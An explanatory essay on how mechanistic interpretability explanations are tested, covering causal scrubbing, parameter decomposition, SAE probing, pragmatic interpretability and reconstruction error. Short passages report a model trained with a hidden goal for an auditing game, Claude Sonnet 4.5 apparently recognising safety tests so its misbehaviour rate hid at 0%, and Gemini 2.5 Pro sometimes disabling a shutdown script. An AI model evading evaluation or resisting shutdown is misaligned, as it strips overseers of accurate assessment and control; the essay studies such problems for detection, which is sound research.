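Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, and on a two-layer language model that can continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. For the first model, they proposed that one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. In their account, two other heads check that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match and that the sequence starts with an opening one. An error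 in this account would allow swaps that change the model's answer, so the test is much more specific than splicing.

But a vague hypothesis can pass easily. If a researcher claims that every detail of the input matters to every part of the model, each activation can be swapped only with itself, and the loss never changes. A good score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how many swaps the hypothesis allowed. Redwood Research responds to this problem by starting with broad hypotheses and making them more specific while watching the score.

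Researchers can test directly for unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a 2024 conference paper, applies statistical tests to published circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly carry out a particular task. One test checks whether a circuit is minimal. For two of the circuits, the researchers could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. These circuits would have passed a test that only checked whether they preserved the model's behaviour.

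Causal scrubbing also can't check names, because it uses only the way a hypothesis groups inputs. If one researcher thinks that A signals "greater than 3" and another thinks it signals "3 or less", their hypotheses allow the same swaps and get the same score. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis. Still, someone who knows exactly which inputs a part of the model treats alike has learned a lot about it, even if they have swapped the names of the two groups.

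The averaged score has the same weakness as in splicing. On a personal website, ronakrm points out that effects on different inputs can cancel, and asks how to interpret a single number. Random swaps can correct a model's mistakes as well as cause new ones, so comparing the losses input by input would be safer.

### Splitting the weights into parts

An SAE describes what a network computes at one point, but not the weights that do the computing. Parameter decomposition describes those weights, aiming to split them into components that add up to the original network, only a few of which are needed on any one input.

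*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version of the method and tested it on three toy models. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method took a lot of compute, and it was also sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced both problems and decomposed slightly larger models. It did so by using much simpler components and by training a function to predict which ones are needed on each input, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains.

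Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied the approach to a whole language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They call their method VPD. It writes each matrix of weights *W* as

$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent, which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. The matrix Δ is the remainder that the subcomponents don't capture. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 per token.

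The equation is exact because Δ is defined as the difference, so it would hold even if the subcomponents were random. The exact sum is therefore no stronger evidence than a perfect round trip through raw instructions. The important test is how well the model works without Δ and without the subcomponents that it supposedly doesn't need.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model without Δ in several ways, and compared each loss with the original model's loss at earlier stages of training:

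| Subcomponents used | Loss | Share of training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones weakened by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with predicted importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row shows that the subcomponents together nearly replace the weights. But someone trying to understand one prediction would look only at the few subcomponents that matter for it, so the last two rows are closer to a test of the explanation. In those rows, the model does about as well as it did after a tenth of its training. Gao and colleagues reported a similar figure, 10%, for an SAE on one layer of GPT-4. VPD decomposes every layer at once, which is harder, but the two models are so different that the comparison is rough.

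The row with random weakening reflects the method's strictest requirement, which is that the model should still work when any combination of the unneeded subcomponents is removed or partly weakened, not only when all of them are removed. Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to some output and another subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary under a simpler test. Removing only one changes the output by 2, which shows that the model was using them.

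A typical token has more than 9,000 unneeded subcomponents, too many to try every combination. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train and test on random combinations and also search for the worst ones. In this search, an optimiser adjusts how much to weaken each unneeded subcomponent to make the model's predictions as different as possible from the original's. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions bore little resemblance to the original ones.

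The decomposition fails by that standard, and Bushnaq and colleagues agree that it isn't robust to 160 steps. They also argue that complete robustness might be undesirable. A long search can combine thousands of tiny effects that would almost never occur together, so some failures may be weak evidence about whether the subcomponents are right. But they don't have a principled way to choose the number of steps, and VPD can look moderately good or hopeless depending on that number.

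Bushnaq and colleagues describe good reconstruction as "necessary (though not sufficient)" for a decomposition to match the model's real mechanisms. VPD also has the gap that a stricter test is meant to close. Training produces unnamed subcomponents, which people or language models interpret afterwards, so the table would be the same even if every interpretation were wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues do provide one check on the interpretations. They used their understanding of some subcomponents to edit the model's weights by hand and change how it predicts emotions, which they present as a proof of concept.

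### Proving a bound from an explanation

All of these tests use a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues instead use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all inputs, without putting anything back into the model. They write a program, called a verifier, that takes the model's weights, uses the explanation to decide what to check, and returns the bound.

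According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a good proof takes little computation and gives a tight bound, meaning one close to the model's true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues used a single-layer transformer to find the largest number in a list. If each list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible lists, and running the model on all of them would give its exact accuracy. This is a valid proof with a perfect bound, but it requires no understanding of how the model works and becomes infeasible as the lists get longer.

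Now suppose a researcher finds that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The verifier can then check, for each of the 2,016 pairs of numbers, that the larger one gets more attention by a wide enough margin. This proof takes much less computation, but the bound is looser because the verifier has to make pessimistic assumptions about everything the explanation leaves out.

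This approach handles bad explanations well. If an explanation is wrong, some checks fail and the bound gets worse, but the verifier never certifies an accuracy the model doesn't have. Vague explanations don't help, because they don't shorten the proof. Gross and colleagues found that they could use the tightness of the bound to grade how faithful an explanation is.

The main obstacle is that small errors with no apparent structure add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 points and ten leftover terms can each shift the score by up to 0.3 either way. A proof has to allow for all ten reducing the lead, by 3 points in total, so it can't guarantee the answer. But if the terms are independent and evenly spread over their range, their total is typically only about 0.5, and the model almost always answers correctly. VPD's long adversarial searches have much the same problem.

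A worst-case proof seems unlikely to work for a language model that has billions of such terms. Gross and colleagues studied only one-layer transformers without MLPs, couldn't shorten one substantial part of their proofs, and reported no qualitatively new insights. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. That would make it more feasible to analyze larger models, but would give up the main advantage that proofs have over testing on a sample.

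The bound also covers only accuracy on a task, which is narrower than equivalence. Two models that always find the largest number could assign different probabilities to the wrong answers, and the proof wouldn't distinguish them. For most of what a language model writes, there is no single correct answer against which to measure accuracy.

### Numerical noise as a pass mark

Except for the proofs, these tests produce scores with no natural pass mark. Requiring bit-identical output would be too strict, because explanations are approximate and because a language model running on a server often doesn't exactly reproduce its own earlier output for the same input.

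Part of the cause is that computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

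Thinking Machines found that outputs vary mainly because the load on the server varies, which changes how many requests the server processes in each batch (quoted in Willison, 2025). The batch size affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers. The same thing happens on other kinds of processor. Many people had assumed that outputs vary because a GPU's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this is rarely the reason.

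The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because a language model builds on its own output. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), from a company that sells code-editing models, gives a figure of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical requests.

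No one can reasonably require a replacement to agree with the original more closely than the original agrees with itself. Patel followed the same rule when he left out two GPU programs whose output changed between runs. For a language model, this noise floor could work as a pass mark in the following way:

1. Run the original model twice on the same text, with different batch sizes, and calculate the KL divergence between the two predictions for each token.
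2. Run the model with the replacement, and calculate the KL divergence from the original for the same tokens.
3. Pass the replacement if its values are no larger than those from the first step, including the largest ones.

On that text, a replacement that passed would be indistinguishable from the original model running on a busier server. Checking the largest values matters because rounding noise changes most tokens slightly, while a faulty explanation might completely change only a few.

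This standard is probably far out of reach for current methods. A model computes a score for each possible token and turns the scores into probabilities. For small changes in those scores, the KL divergence is about half their variance. If noise typically changed each score by 0.01, the KL divergence would be about

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01^2 = 0.00005$$

The mildest version of VPD, with every subcomponent at full strength, raised the loss by about 0.01. If the original model's probabilities are accurate, the average KL divergence is about equal to that increase, so VPD would be at roughly 200 times the floor. The versions with only the necessary subcomponents would be at thousands of times the floor. The noise level of 0.01 is invented, but even noise several times larger wouldn't change the conclusion.

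The floor also depends on the software and the numerical precision, so the pass mark can change without anyone understanding the model better or worse. Thinking Machines published code that makes the order of additions independent of batch size. According to Morph, all the outputs match with this code, but speed falls by about 34%. The noise is then zero, and the pass mark is bit identity again. A researcher could also get an easier pass mark by running the model at lower precision.

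An explanation is also supposed to leave things out. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025), a theoretical account of interpretability, describes the goal as finding algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a model's low-level details. A simplification that drops anything the model uses, even slightly, will probably have an error above the noise floor. The floor is therefore more useful as a limit on how strict a test should be than as a standard explanations must meet.

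A more realistic pass mark would be based on a larger change that people already accept. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, and users generally treat the result as the same model. Researchers could measure how much that rounding changes the predictions and check whether an explanation does any worse, both on ordinary text and on the rare inputs they care about. Choosing the reference would still take judgement, but others could repeat the measurement and dispute the choice.

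## The view that usefulness matters more than equivalence

Some researchers reject the assumption behind any pass mark for equivalence, which is that an explanation should be able to replace the model. They don't think they need full equivalence, which may be unattainable. They think a partial description is worth having if it helps people predict, detect or change a model's behaviour better than simpler methods do.

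*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in late 2025, argues for this view at length. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Zero error would have been excellent, but the team couldn't say what reducing the error without eliminating it allowed anyone to do. It now recommends proxy tasks, which have a measurable result and stand in for a larger goal. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future models, researchers can train a hidden aim into a current model and see whether colleagues who haven't been told about it can discover it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in this pragmatic way.

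Reverse engineers use partial descriptions. *basalt* still works for programs that avoid the instructions it rejects, and Mesa's raw instructions let a developer work on a program that is only partly decoded. In both cases the developer can see the gap and decide whether it matters for the job. Researchers can't see the gap this way with an SAE, so they have to try it on a task to find out whether it is good enough.

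### Detecting a known concept

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activation to predict whether the input has some property, such as a happy tone. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. If SAE features match real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. It might do better than an ordinary probe when training data are scarce or the test data differ from the training data.

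In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with the open model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, a common kind of linear probe.

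Kantamneni and colleagues imitated someone choosing a method in practice. For each task, they selected the method with the best validation score and then measured it on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Trying many SAE probes and reporting whichever did best on the test data would have given SAEs an unfair advantage.

With up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the test score because a method sometimes scores best on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues then cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples and corrupted up to half the labels. SAE probes did not improve the average score under any of these conditions.

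They also did worse than logistic regression on tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on the same text translated into French. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The feature was inactive on the French phrase, a limit not stated in its label.

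Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes did better than the competing probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a competing probe that could also use the whole text, so most of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

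Newer SAE designs improved the probing scores slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 on the practical task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking how many words a dangerous-sounding text contained.

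The probes were trained on 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

A linear probe on the activations scored above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar examples. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar examples, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

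They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which tests whether the information survives at all:

| SAE | Loss of performance on familiar test data | Loss on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the loss on unfamiliar data was about 27 times as large. A researcher who tested only on familiar data would have concluded that the reconstruction kept nearly everything relevant to the task.

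The two studies share authors, including Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, so they are not independent. But the team had invested heavily in SAEs and had reason to hope for a better result. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports similar findings by Wu and colleagues. Across 500 concepts, four simpler methods were better than an SAE at detecting the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning were better than turning up an SAE feature at making a model write about a chosen concept.

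Smith and colleagues took these results together as a reason to give SAE research lower priority. They said that if SAEs were a big step forward, finding tasks where they beat the baselines should not be so hard.

Marks, a researcher who has used SAEs to audit models, disputes what the probing results show. In a comment on the DeepMind report, he argues that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not give better probes, because a linear probe can already use everything in the activation and a reconstruction can't add information. On this argument, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts.

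This is a good objection to treating the results as settling how well SAEs describe a model. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that a model's "true" features might help a probe only a little. The objection is weaker against the practical conclusion, because someone who wants to detect harmful requests should use the linear probe, whatever the reason it works better.

### Finding a concept no one specified

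Peng and colleagues think SAEs are being tested on the wrong tasks. In probing and steering, the researcher names a concept in advance, so other methods can target it directly using labelled examples or instructions. SAEs should have more of an advantage when the researcher is trying to discover what the concept is.

Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines. The method has three steps:

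1. Train an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that a language model produces to represent whole texts.
2. Select the features that best predict how many clicks a headline gets.
3. Have a language model describe each selected feature, which gives a hypothesis such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks".

Movva and colleagues compared the results with hypotheses from the same procedure without the SAE and from other methods, such as asking a language model directly or counting short word sequences. The SAE version produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful.

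This is the strongest positive case here because it includes several baselines without SAEs. Movva is an author of both the study and the position paper, so an independent comparison would be valuable. The result does not depend on the SAE being accurate, because once the method has suggested a concept, such as surprise, researchers can label headlines for it directly and check whether it predicts clicks. This check works even if the SAE feature misses half the headlines that express surprise.

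But the study explains headlines, not the language model that produced the embeddings. A dictionary could be excellent for this purpose and still reveal little about how the model computes anything. Smith and colleagues make a related point about their own positive result. While preparing the harmful-intent data, they noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was active on question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected this before comparing the methods, so the SAE helped improve the dataset on which the linear probe then beat it.

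Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in two public datasets, but could also find them without SAEs. In one, ChatGPT text ended in a full stop more often than human text did. In the other, a collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, an SAE feature for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label for a quarter of them. Logistic regression had also picked out many of the same suspicious sentences.

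The best-known example about a model itself comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a language model adds 36 and 59. They found one feature for adding numbers near 40 and 50 and another for answers ending in 5, which together give 95. Few people would have thought to look for this route. The example shows that feature dictionaries can lead to discoveries, but Peng and colleagues report no comparison with a simpler method in this case, so it doesn't show that dictionaries are the best way to make them.

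### Auditing a model

Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked other researchers to find it, an experiment that Google DeepMind recommends as a proxy task. Some of the researchers used SAEs successfully. Marks has since become less impressed by that success, because searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good baseline. Google DeepMind notes that the researchers had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, which might not be available in a real audit.

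Work on such audits continues. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), for example, uses sparse features as variables to compare a panel of models.

Google DeepMind's favourite example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing safety tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They knew very little about the rest of the network, but they learned that they couldn't trust the 0% score.

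That supports the pragmatic view more than it supports SAEs. The direction came from comparing activations on a single pair of prompts, and SAE features did not do better. The usefulness standard can even favour methods that don't look inside the model. When DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, they read its written reasoning and suspected that the cause was confusion over conflicting instructions. After they told it that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing its task, it always allowed shutdown.

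Some evidence on known concepts favors SAEs. Google DeepMind cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, although they did worse when the text was only in English. Even with this result, the evidence for SAEs is narrower than the evidence for the pragmatic view. SAEs are most convincing as a way to generate hypotheses that researchers then check by other means.

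### What success on a task leaves untested

A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, criticises judging interpretability by a chosen downstream measure. One concern is that a task tests only the part of a description that it uses. For example, a dictionary with an excellent feature for harmful intent would get the same score for detecting harmful intent whether or not it had any features for deception.

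Good performance can also leave it unclear whether the model itself could use the description. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes training SAEs so that new linear classifiers work about as well on reconstructions as on the original activations. Its guarantee applies to classifiers newly trained on the reconstructions. The model's later layers have fixed weights and can't adjust, so they might fail on a reconstruction that works well for a new classifier. Splicing the reconstruction into the model would test for this failure, which the classification task does not test.

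Google DeepMind accepts that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The Sonnet result may have a similar flaw. If the direction that researchers subtracted also contained concepts related to misalignment, removing it could have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team thinks this is unlikely but says researchers need to check for it.

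Defenders of the pragmatic view can reply that equivalence on a test distribution doesn't establish what happens on other data either. For example, the harmful-intent reconstructions lost almost nothing on familiar data but much more on new jailbreaks. A splicing score on ordinary web text could hide the same weakness.

The reply is right about inputs that no one has tested, but on each input that is tested, an equivalence test covers more of what the model does than a usefulness test. If splicing damages the model's ability to translate, KL divergence on a translation prompt can show the damage even if no one was looking for it, while a score for detecting harmful intent can't.

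How much reconstruction error matters depends on what researchers want to claim. Marks doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than the vague, approximate kind. He argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions should already be useful. But he recognises that many people hoped SAEs would lead to "enumerative safety", a plan that relies on an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation. Unknown gaps in that account would undermine the plan, because the dangerous part of the computation could be in one of them.

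Some research may also pay off only when it is nearly complete. If so, testing it on tasks today would end it too early. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it. Its argument is about where the next researcher should work and rests partly on wanting results within about ten years.

The pragmatic view gives up the claim that equivalence was supposed to support, that a network has been fully reverse-engineered. Google DeepMind says it is abandoning complete reverse-engineering, at least "in a strictly technical sense", and considers the error of SAEs far too large for them to count as reverse-engineering. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. A usefulness test can show that a tool beats named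 alternatives at a particular job on particular data, but this doesn't justify claiming that the network has been fully reverse-engineered or that a search of its features has ruled out a hidden goal.

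## Whether the reconstruction error contains computation the features miss

People who accept splicing as a test and people who want a stricter one disagree partly about what the reconstruction error contains. If the model's later layers don't use the error, an SAE with a small error comes close to passing. If they do use it, the error is the undecoded part of the program, and even a small error could contain what the researcher is looking for.

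The size of the reconstruction error doesn't show whether it contains computation the features miss. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists SAE residuals for a range of text and image models and treats their small size as support for assuming that activations are sparse. For the language model Gemma 3 1B, the residual falls from 0.28 with 32 active features to 0.20 with 128. Residuals of this size could be noise, or they could include computation for a skill the model rarely uses.

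We also can't tell from worse predictions whether the features miss computation. Suppose an activation is 3**a** + **b** and the SAE returns 3**a** + **c**, so the error is **b** − **c**. The model may predict worse because **b** is missing or because the SAE added **c**, but only the missing **b** is computation that the features fail to capture.

### Comparing the error with random changes of equal size

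In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024), Gurnee measured how much harm SAE errors do for their size. The experiments used GPT-2 small and a set of SAEs for its residual stream with 32 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. On 2 million tokens, Gurnee replaced the activation at one layer either with its reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance:

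$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\| = \|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_{rand}\|$$

The two replacements had errors of the same size, but the reconstruction gave a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer, so the damage depends on more than the size of the error. For SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

Several controls ruled out simple explanations:

- SAE reconstructions tend to be too short. But when Gurnee shortened the original activation to the same length without changing its direction, the KL divergence was almost zero.
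- Errors on many tokens might reinforce one another in a way that random changes don't. But when Gurnee replaced the activation on a single token, the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage on that token.
- A few disastrous tokens might have raised the average. But the whole distribution of KL values was higher, not just its tail.

When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each, many reconstructions did about as much damage as the random points, and many did far more.

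Gurnee concluded that SAE errors are systematic, but also suspected a problem with the random baseline. A random change is equally likely to point in any direction, and some directions may not affect the model's output. Suppose an activation has 1,000 dimensions and the later layers use only 500. On average, half of a random change's squared length falls in the unused dimensions. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so an error entirely within the used dimensions would cause about twice the KL divergence of a random change of the same size, even if nothing else distinguished it.

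Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this explanation with a better baseline. They moved the original activation in the direction of the difference between two activations from unrelated text. They also did this with pairs of artificial activations that had the same mean and covariance as real ones. Both methods move the activation mostly in directions along which real activations vary.

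They reproduced the finding that SAE errors do more damage than ordinary random changes. Their new changes, however, generally did about as much damage as the SAE errors, with considerable variation between layers. At layer 6, where they compared SAEs with different L0, the new changes and the SAE errors did nearly equal damage.

This is a good answer to the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but the errors still do harm. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations from unrelated texts is a mixture of features from both. An error that does as much damage as such a mixture probably lies in directions that the later layers use. However, an SAE that had all the right features but got their strengths slightly wrong would also make errors in those directions, so neither experiment shows that features are missing.

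Lee and Heimersheim also varied the length of the change. The KL divergence typically stayed nearly flat at first and then rose more steadily. This plateau supports the argument that models tolerate small errors. But Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations out of SAE features, which they call latents, and found that these lacked the plateaus even after they matched some statistical and geometric properties of real activations. They concluded that real activations aren't simply "bags of SAE latents". GPT-2 evidently responds to something about how features combine that their construction left out.

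### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of the reconstruction error a linear map could predict from the original activation.

Suppose an activation contains two features at right angles, and the dictionary has only the first. The error is then the second feature's contribution, which a linear map can read from the activation. Now suppose the dictionary has both features, but the encoder sets the second one's strength to zero whenever it is below 0.2. The error then equals that strength below 0.2 and is zero above it, so no linear map fits it well. How well a linear map predicts the error therefore helps distinguish missing features from other causes.

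Engels and colleagues used public SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted the linear maps on 150,000 of them and tested the maps on the rest. The maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A similar regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

The predicted error had a cosine similarity of around 0.5 with the activation, so the maps weren't just correcting reconstructions that were too short. That correction would have pointed in the same direction as the activation, giving a similarity near 1.

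Engels and colleagues then split each activation into three parts:

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + B\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

Here *B***x** is the linear prediction of the error, and **r** is the rest, which they call nonlinear error. They compared SAEs with dictionaries of different sizes but about the same L0. In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat. If the middle-layer trend continues, SAEs with larger dictionaries will keep learning missing features but will never remove the nonlinear error. This fits an earlier result from Gao and colleagues, who found that reconstruction error seemed to level off above zero as they added features to their SAEs.

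A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. So the nonlinear error looks less like a sum of missing features, but the differences are too small to rule out that it contains some.

A more powerful encoder using the same dictionary reduced total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The error is therefore unlikely to come simply from the encoder choosing poorly among features the dictionary already had.

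The nonlinear error makes the model's predictions worse. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. But this doesn't show that the nonlinear error contains computation. In the abstract of the published version, they postulate "introduced error", which the SAE itself creates. Adding this back would improve the predictions by cancelling the SAE's mistakes, like the unwanted **c** in the example above, without restoring anything that was missing.

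### Newer evidence

Gurnee also hypothesized that SAEs neglect dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. For example, GPT-2 small represents a token's position using about 20 directions, so an SAE that recorded position accurately would use much of its allowance of active features on every token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that the dense features SAEs do learn have functional roles in the model and aren't just training noise. That makes it more plausible that a limit on active features pushes useful information into the error, although the evidence comes from features the SAEs kept.

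*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives what a fully trained SAE can leave in its error. If a pattern in the error were too similar to an existing feature, changing that feature to include it would lower the training loss, so the SAE would not yet be fully trained. A pattern that varies widely while the dictionary's features are inactive can remain in the error.

The paper then takes SAEs trained on web text and tests them on other kinds of data. On code, SAEs of several sizes violated the condition, so their errors contained structure that they could usefully have captured. The clearest cases were features that responded to whitespace in code but to formatting or byte-level information in web text. A low error on web text is therefore weak evidence that an SAE captures the structure in code. These tests find structure in the error but don't establish that the model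 uses it.

SAE designs can also make errors less harmful to the model's predictions without making them smaller. *ReSAE* (2026) removes a linearly predictable component from the activations before training the SAEs, then adds it back to the reconstruction. The resulting SAEs explain less of the variance than standard ones, but the model's predictions degrade less when the reconstructions replace activations at several layers of Pythia-1.4B at once.

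In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin suggests that networks encode how features combine as well as the features themselves, and that an ordinary SAE can't capture this because its dictionary consists of separate directions. If so, some of the nonlinear error would be real computation, not a by-product of the SAE. These results make it unsafe to assume that the error is harmless, but they don't establish how much of it the model needs.

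### Adding the error back

Researchers who want to trace how a model produces an answer need a description that gives the same answer. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, get one by treating the error as part of the model:

1. They run the model and record an activation **x**.
2. They compute the SAE's reconstruction **x̂** and subtract it from **x** to get the error **ε**.
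3. They rewrite the activation as the sum of its features, the constant offset and the error:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

Here **v**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. The rewritten activation equals the original by construction, so the model's output doesn't change. An untrained SAE would pass this test too, because its error would contain everything its features missed.

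Marks and colleagues can then measure the effect of each feature and each error node. For example, they run the model on "The teacher", give one node the value it had on "The teachers", and measure how much this changes the probability of "are" relative to "is". If "are" becomes relatively more likely, the node contributes to the model's choice of verb. Running the model separately for every node would take too long, so they estimate these effects from gradients and keep the nodes with large effects as the circuit.

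In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, the errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses error nodes across a whole model. It replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and every later one. When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model was used without error nodes, the top token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

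To study one prompt, they add the missing part of each MLP's output at every token and fix the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their values from the original run. The replacement then matches every output exactly, but the improvement from 50% agreement comes from these changes, not from better features. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for the same method, also includes error nodes in its graphs.

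Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match doesn't guarantee that the replacement works like the original. They therefore change features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with their graph. In the earlier example of adding 36 and 59, they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer changed from 95 to 98. The last digit was what 9 + 9 would give and the tens digit stayed the same, as expected if the model computes the two digits along separate paths. The result fit less well when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, because the answer was 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

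### Where the comparison with raw instructions fails

Like a raw instruction, an error node can make a round trip exact without explaining anything, but there are important differences.

Each raw instruction is in one place, so if a disassembly has ten, a developer can list them and trust the decoded instructions around them. The same goes for the instructions that *basalt* rejects. An SAE, by contrast, has some error on practically every token. The 18-layer model has 17 layers with MLPs, so a 100-token prompt produces 1,700 error nodes. Counting them is pointless because the number depends only on the length of the prompt and the number of layers.

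A raw instruction also keeps working when the program's input changes, because the processor can execute its bits even if no one can read them. But an error node contains a vector recorded during one run, so for a new prompt the researcher has to run the original model again and compute a new error. In the graphs from Ameisen and colleagues, error nodes have no incoming connections, so researchers can use them to trace what an error affects but not how the model produced it.

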